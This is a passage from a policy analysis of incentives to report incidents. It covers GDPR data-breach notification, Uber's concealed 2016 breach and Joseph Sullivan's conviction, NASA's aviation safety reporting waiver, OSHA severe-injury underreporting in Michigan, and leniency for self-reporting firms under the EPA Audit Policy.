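By September 2018, the ICO's breach line was receiving around 500 calls a week, according to *CBI Cyber Security* (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018), a speech by the regulator's deputy commissioner. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. These calls aren't all defensive over-reporting, since it is sensible to ask whether a rule applies. But Dipple-Johnstone also complained that some organizations reported breaches just to be transparent, to manage their perceived risk,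 or because they thought they had to report everything.

The size of the maximum fine could explain much of this over-reporting. Suppose, as in the first section, that a report costs €5,000 to prepare and that the regulator would discover an omission 20% of the time. If the organization fears a €10 million fine, reporting is worthwhile even if the chance that the breach is reportable is only 0.25%. If it expects a fine of €450,000, which is closer to what regulators later imposed for late notice, the chance must be at least about 5.6%. Over-reporting should have declined as organizations learned how large the fines were, but the ICO's one-third figure comes from the first few months and doesn't show whether that happened.

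Other callers told the ICO too little. Dipple-Johnstone described people who reported a breach affecting lots of customers and then said that their general counsel hadn't authorized them to say more. Such a partial report may be innocent, because a company three days into an investigation often doesn't know much.

Many organizations also missed the 72-hour deadline. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) used a freedom of information request to show that 7,340 of the 21,705 breaches notified since May 2018 reached the ICO late. Some of those organizations may have had good reasons for the delay, which the figures don't record.

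### What the national counts measure

Across Europe, organizations reported an average of 443 breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% on the year before, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The number had been roughly flat for several years. ComplianceHub.Wiki, summarizing the firm's survey, attributes the rise to more cyberattacks, more media attention and new laws that have their own reporting duties.

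The Netherlands had the most notifications per head, at 224 per 100,000 people, followed by Liechtenstein at 182 and Denmark at 167. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants and had only about 73 notifications, so a few careless companies could change its rate a lot. The Dutch rate is more reliable because it is based on 39,773 notifications. Germany has nearly five times as many people as the Netherlands but had 34,467 notifications, or about 41 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the Dutch rate.

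Dutch organizations are unlikely to lose data five times as often as German ones, since both countries are rich and highly digital, and criminals can attack either from anywhere. Dutch organizations have had longer to get used to reporting, because a national law required it from 2016, and many of their notifications concern small mistakes such as letters sent to the wrong address. A German organization may decide that the same mistake poses no risk and only record it internally. Unnoticed breaches probably also explain some of the difference. A study of American notification letters found that retailers and similar businesses reported the fewest breaches but had the highest share caused by hacking, which suggests that they were missing many of their ordinary leaks.

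Fear of being punished for reporting doesn't explain Germany's low rate very well. German law bars authorities from using a notification in proceedings to fine the organization that made it, unless the organization agrees. That protection evidently hasn't been enough to bring German reporting up to the Dutch level.

### Fines for late notice

Two of the best-known fines for late notification went to companies that had reported themselves. In December 2018, Twitter learned of a flaw that had made some users' protected tweets public. The report came through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find security flaws and report them without exploiting them. Twitter's American staff recognized by January 3 that this was probably a breach under European law, but the Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible heard about it only on January 7. It notified Ireland's Data Protection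 Commission the next day.

The subsidiary had reported within about a day of hearing about the breach, but the Commission held that it ought to have been aware by January 3. In December 2020 it fined the company €450,000 for late notice and inadequate records. Under this reading, the notification period can start when an organization would have known of a breach if its internal reporting had worked, so an organization that avoids finding out may still be late. California's SB 53 leaves open whether its reporting period can start the same way.

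The Dutch data-protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a data breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their login details, and used them to access the bookings of more than 4,000 people. Booking.com learned of the breach on January 13, 2019 and reported it on February 7.

Neither fine came near the maximum, which for Twitter was about $60 million. In both cases the regulator could establish the delay because the company had reported the breach, so a company that has already missed the deadline has the same incentive to stay silent that NHTSA's audit of Tesla created. Regulators can weaken that incentive by rarely punishing lateness, but this also weakens the incentive to report on time. They seem to punish it rarely, given how many late reports the ICO received.

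### A higher threshold and a longer deadline

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Organizations would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to result in a "high risk" to people, and would have 96 hours to do it, according to LexBlog (2025). They would all use the same template. (This proposal is separate from the July 2026 amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act.)

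The authorities that would receive fewer reports support the changes. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed both in February 2026, even though they opposed other parts of the package. NHTSA similarly favoured receiving fewer reports of minor crashes.

The higher threshold would, however, give organizations more reason to persuade themselves that a breach isn't high-risk. At present, an organization with a moderately serious breach can tell the regulator without telling its customers, and the regulator can order it to inform them if it thinks the risk is high. The Commission's proposal would set the same threshold for telling the regulator as for telling the people affected, so admitting that a breach is reportable would usually mean announcing it to customers as well. The regulator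 would no longer see the borderline cases. It could still inspect internal records, but it would have to do so much more often than it needs to now.

The extra day seems less important. It would turn some late reports into punctual ones and might make them more complete.

None of this is law yet. On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that also includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants each country to run its own entry point for incident reports instead of the single EU portal the Commission wanted. Talks can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position. The package was still in the legislative process on December 3, according to Pliauškaitė's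 *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

### Uber's $100,000 bug bounty

The most famous concealed breach in the United States is Uber's. In the autumn of 2016 two hackers got into the company's data on Amazon's servers. They took the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025), and demanded money.

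When the hackers' email arrived, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's data security because of an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the agency about ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, where the usual maximum was $10,000. The hackers also signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

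Uber's staff described the payment to the hackers as a bug bounty, which made a data theft look like a routine security test. State laws required Uber to report the theft, but they didn't require companies to report such tests. Employers that say New York City's law doesn't cover their hiring software can point to an ambiguous definition, whereas Uber's description was false and Uber needed the hackers to go along with it.

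Uber concealed the breach for about a year, until a new chief executive found out and made it public in November 2017. In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. That is about $2.60 for each customer whose data the hackers took, and almost 1,500 times what Uber had paid the hackers. Meanwhile, the hackers had gone on to attack another company, an attack that a prompt report to the police might have prevented.

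In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and actively hiding it (US Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison.

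Sullivan appealed, mainly over the jury instructions on obstruction. The Ninth Circuit rejected his arguments in March 2025. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) reports the court's view that calling the hack a bug bounty and having the hackers sign agreements afterwards didn't make it legal. In November 2025 the court issued an amended opinion and refused to rehear the case (McKeown, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). In June 2026, nearly ten years after the breach, the Supreme Court declined to take it (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

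### What personal liability adds

A fine on a company deters concealment only if the people who decide whether to report care about the company's money. A security chief might expect to lose her job if a breach becomes public, whether the company reports it or someone else exposes it. If losing the job would cost her $1 million and the chance of exposure is 20%, reporting costs her $1 million and staying silent costs her $200,000 on average. A $148 million settlement hardly affects her choice, because the shareholders pay it. She will therefore conceal the breach even when reporting would be much better for the company.

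Personal liability can lead her to report, but only if the penalty is large. With her figures, the first section's inequality implies that she reports only if avoiding the personal penalty is worth more than $4 million to her. A $50,000 fine is far too small. A criminal record, years of legal proceedings and a real risk of prison might be enough, and she can't pass them on to her employer or an insurer.

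People also remain personally liable after they leave a company. Sullivan lost his job at Uber in 2017, and prosecutors charged him in 2020. Personal liability can make detection more likely too, because colleagues may become witnesses. A lawyer who had worked on Uber's response testified against Sullivan in return for immunity.

Prosecuting individuals also has drawbacks. Sullivan wasn't the only person at Uber who knew about the payment, and at sentencing the judge asked why prosecutors hadn't charged the chief executive of the time. If only the security chief goes on trial, other executives can leave the decision to her and still benefit from her silence. Security chiefs might respond by reporting everything, or by having lawyers or a committee decide so that no one person is responsible. They also have a reason to avoid learning too much, since a person can't commit misprision without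 knowing about the felony.

Sullivan's crimes in the Uber case were obstruction and misprision. Neither consists of missing a notification deadline, so the case doesn't show that an executive can go to prison for failing to notify customers. Obstruction required an official proceeding, and even the Justice Department accepted, when it opposed Supreme Court review, that prosecutors must connect the conduct to such a proceeding (MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026)). Misprision required active concealment, and the false agreements were part of it. A security chief who paid nobody and said nothing, and whose company wasn't under investigation, would be much harder to convict. The case probably deters elaborate cover-ups more than it deters silence.

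### Did state laws make managers hold back bad news?

A law that gets breaches reported may still lead managers to withhold other bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, looked for evidence of this in share prices. Managers can usually hide bad news only for a while, and when it all comes out at once, the share price crashes. A rise in the risk of crashes is therefore a sign that managers have been withholding bad news.

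States passed their notification laws in different years, so the researchers could compare firms newly subject to a law with firms that weren't yet. In an invented example, if the share of firms whose stock crashes in a year rose from 10% to 13% in states that adopted a law and from 10% to 11% in states that didn't, the researchers would attribute one point of the three-point rise to changes that affected all states and the other two points to the law.

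Obaydin and colleagues found that the laws increased crash risk. They suggest that managers expected investors to overreact to compulsory breach announcements and withheld other bad news to soften the effect. If so, the laws may have made organizations disclose breaches while leaving investors less informed about other problems, such as falling sales.

Even if the laws brought more breaches into the open, market reactions to the breach announcements themselves probably explain only a small part of the result. Researchers often count a week as a crash only if a share's return is more than about three standard deviations below its usual level, which for a typical share might mean a fall of 15%. Amir, Levi and Livne measured far smaller average falls after cyberattacks, even for attacks that companies had withheld.

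A more serious difficulty is deciding which firms each law affected. Breach laws generally protect a state's residents, wherever the company is based. A Texas retailer with customers in California had to notify them of breaches from 2003, years before Texas had a law. These studies usually assign a firm to the state where it has its headquarters, so many firms in the comparison group were already subject to another state's law. That would normally make the measured effect too small. The estimate could instead be too large if the states that acted early were home to industries whose shares were becoming more volatile for other reasons. The hoarding is also inferred from prices, since nobody observed managers withholding information. The inference is reasonable, but I would give it less weight than direct evidence from internal documents.

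Researchers who used the same differences in timing disagree about whether the laws made firms more secure. One analysis found fewer breaches after firms came under a law, but another found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. These counts are hard to interpret because a notification law also changes how many breaches become public.

Companies can also comply with a notification law and still limit the attention a breach gets. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) examined US breach announcements from 2008 to 2018, using the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the news was each day. They found that firms timed their announcements for busy news days. *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022) reports their estimate that this cut the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million. A company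 can do this only if the law gives it several weeks to announce, as many state laws do. Europe's 72-hour deadline leaves much less choice, but it applies to the report to the regulator, and companies have more freedom over when they tell the public.

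## Aviation safety reports and workplace injury reports

Irish and Dutch regulators fined Twitter and Booking.com for reporting data breaches late, a risk that a company can avoid by never reporting. American aviation has instead rewarded reporting since the 1970s, because a pilot who reports an honest mistake can escape punishment for it. American employers get no such protection when they report a serious injury, and they can be fined if they don't report it.

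Pilots and other aviation workers now submit about 11,000 reports a month. In Michigan, the best-studied state, employers did not report more than half of the severe injuries they were required to. This comparison makes aviation look better than the evidence supports, because nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report.

### A waiver for pilots who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident weeks earlier. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*, no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

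The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid for such a system and had NASA run it from 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Each form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and the date. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip, remove from the record everything that could identify the reporter, and destroy the original report.

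The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. If the FAA learns from another source, such as radar data, that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record a violation. But NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.
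- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Say a pilot strays into restricted airspace, thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice, and would lose $20,000 in pay during a suspension. Filing a report is then worth $1,000 on average and takes perhaps half an hour. The more likely the FAA is to notice, the more the report is worth, so good detection encourages reporting, as it does under fines. Filing adds almost no risk, because NASA doesn't tell the FAA who sent the report.

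A pilot who broke a rule on purpose gains nothing by reporting it, so the system collects reports of honest mistakes and hazards, such as a confusing runway sign, and probably very few reports of misconduct.

NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early days of its reporting program and 8,841 a month in 2023. The average rose to about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators.

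### What changed in Denmark

Denmark is usually cited as evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports. Its parliament changed the law in 2001 after air traffic controllers explained that they kept quiet about dangerous incidents for fear of punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year under the new law, compared with 15 the year before. These are Naviair's original figures, as given by GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety.

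Most of that 65-fold increase came from kinds of event that controllers had rarely reported before, including small deviations and technical faults. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by a little over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). These increases are still large, and they lasted. The Danish regulator received 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

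It is harder to say how much of the increase came from immunity, because the law changed several things at once. It made voluntary reporting compulsory, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that failing to report an incident became punishable by a fine. Someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from punishment unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity, and the regulator issued lists of what to report. Because Denmark combined immunity with a penalty for nondisclosure, its experience doesn't show that immunity works better than a penalty.

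An earlier episode better isolates the effect of confidentiality. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish regulator to release the contents of its reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, shows that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Accident investigators had also stopped passing on extra information, which may explain part of the fall. But there was no new law or fine that could have affected reporting, so the release was probably the main cause.

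### Compulsory reports and protection across Europe

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 has applied a similar combination since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report certain types of event within 72 hours, and their organizations have another 72 hours to notify the national authority. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking these rules.

In return, a state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that it learned about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

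The European protection gives reporters less than the American waiver does. An American pilot can produce the strip to claim the waiver even when the FAA has found out some other way, but a European pilot whose mistake also shows up on radar has no such promise from the state. The European protection makes a report less dangerous to the person who files it but offers little reward, so the legal duty has to supply more of the motive.

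Reporting has grown in Europe, though the regulation is only one possible cause. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, received 2,029 reports in 2025, about 20 times as many as 15 years earlier, according to its *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored*. Part of that growth came before the regulation. The Swiss authorities attribute a recent rise partly to a better reporting culture and partly to the recovery in air traffic, according to Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland*.

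### Airlines have more to lose than pilots

Immunity for reporters protects individuals, whose position differs from a company's in several ways. Filing a report takes a pilot half an hour and may save the pilot's career. The report often concerns somebody else's failing, such as a badly marked taxiway, which the pilot loses nothing by revealing. A company that reports its own violation may have to ground aircraft, pay for repairs and face lawsuits, even if its fine is waived. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but would have difficulty disguising an airline that had skipped inspections on a large part of its fleet.

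The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which dates from the early 1990s, is therefore a closer parallel to rules for AI companies. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can tell the FAA and receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. The violation must be inadvertent, the airline must stop it immediately, and it must carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. It also has to come forward before the FAA learns of the violation by other means. (Pilots can use NASA's waiver even after the FAA has caught them, as long as they meet the ten-day limit.)

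Southwest Airlines used the programme in March 2007 to tell the FAA that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s on about 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The FAA's supervising inspector accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying uninspected planes for about another week. Two other FAA inspectors blew the whistle. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year.

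The disclosure brought a serious lapse to the FAA's attention. But the programme relied on an inspector to make sure the airline had stopped the violation, and he didn't. NASA never has to make that kind of judgement about a pilot, because it only collects information. A regulator that waives a company's fine in return for a fix has to verify the fix, and it may be reluctant to embarrass a company that has cooperated. The FAA does not appear to publish an estimate of how many violations airlines find and don't disclose, so it is unclear how well the waiver works even when inspectors do their job.

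### Do more reports mean safer flights?

A change in the number of reports can reflect a change in how much is going wrong or in how willing people are to report it. Monthly reports to ACSF's programme, in which employees report through their companies, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF offers several possible explanations, including milder weather, better safety and less willingness to take part, but the count can't show which of them apply.

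Danish figures on private planes that entered a runway without permission have the same problem. Christensen shows 23 cases in 2002, 52 in 2003 and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006. A safety campaign that the regulator ran in the autumn of 2002 may have made pilots more alert to these errors, so that they first reported more of them and later made fewer. That is plausible, since the total number of reports of all kinds held up, but some private pilots may have lost interest in reporting.

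Reports improve safety only if someone reads them and acts. NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, or one for every 278 reports. Some led to simple repairs. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and its staff has not always kept up with the reports. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the director of NASA's reporting system said funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts read every report, but they fully processed only 20%.

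The main argument for collecting so many reports is that near misses show how accidents happen, before anyone is hurt. The TWA crash supports this argument, because a warning from United's crew might have prevented the accident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* makes the same argument about near misses involving AI agents. But the number of reports is a poor measure of success, because one useful warning can do more good than thousands of routine reports.

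### The duty to report severe injuries

Since January 2015, American employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours when an accident at work causes a worker to lose a limb, finger or eye or to be admitted to the hospital as an inpatient. They must report a death within eight hours. Before 2015, they had to report hospital admissions only if at least three workers were admitted.

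Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations, according to *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016). Michaels then headed OSHA, which is part of the Department of Labor. The total excludes states that run their own safety agencies. OSHA had expected about 12,000, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year*.

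Michaels writes that in most of the cases OSHA inspected, it would never have learned of the hazard without the reports. OSHA's south-eastern office noticed in the reports that workers in supermarkets and restaurants kept losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations.

### How many injuries are missing

Michaels estimated that employers had failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. He based this on several factors, but the only measurement he named was the number of injury claims in some states' workers' compensation systems, which pay for treatment and lost wages. He didn't publish the calculation. A later audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018), estimated that about 23,000 employers had unreported injuries by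 April 2017. This appears to be the same estimate in another form, because employers had reported 23,282 severe injuries by then, and if half of all severe injuries went unreported, the number unreported would be the same.

Better evidence has come from Michigan, where hospitals must separately report work injuries to the state. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the hospitals' records with employers' reports by name, date and injury. It found that employers had reported 43.6% of the 2,887 workers whose hospitalization between 2016 and 2018 should have been reported. *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, by the same researchers, found that employers had reported 575 of 1,366 amputations, or 42.1%.

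Even these shares are probably too high, because some injuries appear in neither set of records. Hospitals recorded 362 of the 575 amputations that employers reported, or 63%. If hospitals also recorded 63% of the amputations that employers did not report, their total of 1,153 implies about 1,831 amputations altogether, of which employers reported only 31%. Reilly and colleagues reached the same total with a more elaborate model. The calculation assumes that an employer is no more likely to report an injury if a hospital treated it. Serious injuries are probably more likely to appear in both sets of records, in which case the true total is even higher.

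The Michigan data also suggest that Michaels's estimate was cautious. Only 53% of the amputations had led to a paid workers' compensation claim, so a comparison based on claims can miss many of the injuries that employers don't report.

Employers with at least 250 workers reported 68% of amputations, compared with 18% for those with ten or fewer. Many small employers may not have known about the rule, and a larger fine can help with that only if they hear about the fine. Among employers the state inspected, those with a union were also more likely to have reported, perhaps because a union knows the rule and can complain.

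Some employers filed reports that the rule didn't require, about events such as heart attacks, car crashes and brief visits to an emergency department. Reilly and colleagues excluded 257 such reports. About one in six reports about hospital treatment was unnecessary, while more than half of the required ones were missing. In the first section's model, a fine can produce both problems at once, though confusion about the rule would do the same.

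Other injury records have similar gaps. Many employers must also send OSHA an annual summary of injuries, but GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that OSHA received summaries for only 35% of the workplaces covered in 2016. The Labor Department's inspector general was still reporting that injury data were missing in November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

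### Why silence can be cheaper

Reporting an amputation may lead to an inspection of the employer. The Michigan figures show how much more likely an inspection is when an employer reports an amputation than when it doesn't.

| Amputations in Michigan, 2016–2018 | Employer reported | Employer did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 575 | 791 |
| State inspected the workplace | 251 (44%) | 76 (10%) |
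| Median time from injury to inspection | 25 days | 125 days |
| Inspector cited a hazard still unfixed | 50% of inspections | 70% of inspections |
| State cited the employer for late or missing report | 9 | 45 |

The average inspection led to $2,896 in fines. At that rate, an employer that reported an amputation could expect to pay about $1,260. One that didn't report could expect to pay about $280 and would face a 5.7% chance of a further fine for not reporting. Reporting would be cheaper only if that further fine exceeded roughly $17,000. This estimate is rough because the state chose which workplaces to inspect and the average already includes some fines for not reporting. It also leaves out the cost of repairs. Michigan can use hospital records to find employers that don't report, but most states can't, so the necessary fine may be higher elsewhere.

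Actual fines have been much lower. OSHA at first charged $1,000 for an unreported injury. In March 2016 it raised the standard fine to $5,000, or up to $7,000 where local officials thought it necessary. It fined one employer $70,000 for wilfully failing to report. A 2015 law then raised the maximum for any serious violation to $12,471, and that maximum reached $16,550 in 2025, according to ISHN (2026). It did not rise in 2026 because a shutdown kept the government from issuing the inflation figure used to adjust it.

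Employers rarely pay the maximum fine for failing to report an injury. In one case, a saw operator at a home improvement centre in Michigan lost two fingers in a conveyor, and the employer didn't report it. Inspectors arrived 170 days later, found the machinery still unguarded, and fined the company a total of $2,400 for all the violations, including the missing report.

It's unclear whether the larger federal fines have produced more reports. The share of injuries that Michigan employers reported didn't rise significantly from 2016 to 2018, but Michigan runs its own safety agency and sets its own fines, so this is not a good test of the federal increase.

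OSHA has also tried to make employers less afraid to report injuries. In 2015 it answered 62% of reports by asking the employer to investigate the injury and propose a remedy, without sending an inspector. This probably encourages honest employers to report, but it can leave hazards in place. The inspector general estimated that in 87% of these cases OSHA either recorded no justification for letting the employer investigate or closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard had been fixed.

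The inspector general also wanted OSHA to penalize every late report, after finding that OSHA had wrongly let off 17 of 21 late reporters in a sample. Consistent fines would give employers more reason to meet the deadline but less reason to report once they had missed it, as with Tesla's late crash reports. OSHA could reduce that problem by fining late reporters much less than employers that never report.

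### Bonuses and fear inside the firm

A report to OSHA starts with someone telling the employer about an injury, and workers often have reasons not to. OSHA inspected employers' injury records between 2009 and 2012 and found violations at nearly half of the workplaces. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, employees told inspectors that the main causes of underreporting were fear of reprisal and company disciplinary programmes.

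Safety bonuses can have the same effect without any threat. If each member of a crew of 20 receives $500 when nobody reports an injury for three months, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs her colleagues a total of $9,500. She may decide to strap her wrist and say nothing, and her colleagues may encourage her. The company's reported injury rate then falls although the work is no safer. Michaels mentions employers that had offered prizes for not reporting injuries and, after dealing with OSHA, began to reward workers for removing hazards instead.

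Workers' silence probably explains few of the unreported amputations, because an amputation is hard for a supervisor to overlook. When Reilly and colleagues wrote to workers whose hospital records were incomplete, all 74 who replied about a hospital admission said their employer knew. Bonuses and fear are more likely to keep workers from reporting sprains, cuts and near misses, which could have warned the employer before an amputation happened.

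Managers can face the same pressure. If a site manager's bonus depends on a low injury rate, he has a personal reason not to tell head office about an injury that it would have reported. Some employers go further and hide the evidence. Michaels describes one that waited three days to report a worker's fall through a roof. Meanwhile it bought the missing safety equipment and coached other workers to say they had always had it.

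A staffing agency reported that a temporary worker had lost a finger at a manufacturer's factory. When inspectors arrived, the manufacturer had parked forklifts in front of the doors to a production line, turned off the lights and told the workers to be quiet. The inspectors found the line anyway, with exposed machinery that could have injured others. The agency didn't run the factory, so it had less to fear from an inspection than the manufacturer did.

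Since 2016 OSHA has explicitly forbidden employers to punish workers for reporting injuries. It still allows bonuses for low injury rates, as long as employers take steps to keep the bonuses from discouraging reports. An inspector can check whether a company has taken these steps much more easily than whether a worker with a sprained wrist would report the injury.

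## Reduced penalties for companies that report themselves

An employer that hides an amputation expects that no inspector will find out. Regulators can encourage reporting by raising fines for nondisclosure or by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, as the FAA does with airlines. American authorities offer this kind of leniency for pollution, price-fixing cartels and corporate crime. It works best on companies that already fear being caught. But most of the environmental violations that companies reported in the 1990s were minor, and reducing penalties too much can make breaking the law cheaper.

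### How a discount can leave deterrence unchanged

The basic theory comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, a firm gains b by breaking the law. The regulator inspects it with probability p and fines it s for a violation, so the firm breaks the law if b is at least ps. The regulator then offers a lower fine, r, to any firm that admits a violation before an inspection. A firm with something to admit accepts if

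r ≤ ps.

If the regulator sets r equal to ps, breaking the law costs as much on average as it did before, so the same firms break it, but now they all report themselves.

Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of catching a hidden violation and fines the firm $10 million if it does. A firm that stays silent pays $1 million on average, so a guaranteed fine of $990,000 for reporting itself is enough to make it come forward. This reduces the average cost of breaking the law by only $10,000, which will tempt very few additional firms to break it.

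Reducing the fine for companies that report themselves has the same effect as penalizing nondisclosure. Cutting a $10 million fine to $990,000 for a firm that reports its violation gives it the same reasons to report as fining every violation $990,000 and adding $9.01 million if the firm hid it.

Kaplow and Shavell's main argument for the discount is that it saves on inspections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken the law, and a regulator inspects a tenth of all firms at $50,000 per inspection. If the 100 offenders report themselves, the regulator samples only the other 900, so it makes 90 inspections instead of 100 and saves $500,000. But it also has to handle 100 reports instead of about ten cases, so the discount saves money only if handling a case costs less than about $5,600. Kaplow and Shavell give the cost of handling reports as one reason why the police don't ask drivers to report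 their own illegal left turns.

Earlier repair may be the larger benefit. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that firms that stay silent pay for a clean-up only when the regulator catches them. If all 100 offenders have leaking tanks and inspectors find ten, the other 90 tanks keep leaking. If each of those leaks would do another $2 million of damage and costs $500,000 to stop, getting the 90 firms to report is worth a net $135 million, far more than the savings on inspections.

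A discount for self-reporting can also weaken a firm's incentive to avoid looking for problems. As the first section showed, a large fine for hiding a known fault gives firms more reason to stay ignorant. In this example, the fine is for the violation itself, so a firm that doesn't look still expects to pay $1 million, while one that finds the problem and reports it can settle for $990,000.

### What the theory takes for granted

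The offer works only if the regulator keeps funding credible inspections after firms start reporting, even when those inspections find nothing. If every offender reports, inspectors will find no violations at the remaining firms, and a legislature may cut inspections to save money. If the chance of detection falls to 2%, a firm that stays silent expects to pay only $200,000, so no firm will report and pay $990,000.

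A single discount also can't suit firms with different chances of detection. A firm that sees a 5% chance of being caught faces an expected penalty of $500,000, less than the $990,000 it would pay if it reported itself. It therefore stays silent, and the violations that are hardest to detect go unreported. A firm with a 30% chance of being caught used to face an expected penalty of $3 million. It can now report itself and pay $990,000, so breaking the law costs it much less than before.

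The simple version treats the fine as the only cost of exposure. Suppose customers would also sue for $2 million once they knew. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.1 × $12 million, or $1.2 million, while reporting costs $2 million plus whatever fine remains. Even if the regulator waived the entire fine, reporting would cost $800,000 more than silence, and the regulator usually can't waive other people's claims.

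Kaplow and Shavell recognize that many offenders don't report themselves. Some underestimate their chance of being caught, some don't know they have broken a rule, and some are well hidden. Kaplow and Shavell also think regulators often offer too small a discount for reporting. If an offender has a 10% chance of being caught, the discount has to be at least 90% to make reporting worthwhile, and many actual discounts are much smaller.

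### The EPA's Audit Policy

In the early 1990s, American companies complained that they had little reason to look for their own environmental violations. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), some firms discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, told the regulator and received significant fines. The best-known case involved Coors, the brewer, in Colorado.

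The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. Its fines have two parts. One recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the cost of a filter it didn't install, and the other punishes the firm according to the gravity of the violation. A firm that reports itself still owes the first part but can escape the second completely, if it meets these conditions:

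- It found the violation through systematic auditing or a compliance system. (A firm that found it some other way gets a 75% reduction.)
- It told the EPA within 21 days of discovery, before the agency or anyone else was likely to find out.
- It corrected the problem, usually within 60 days, took steps to prevent another, and cooperated.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five.
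- The violation did no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement.

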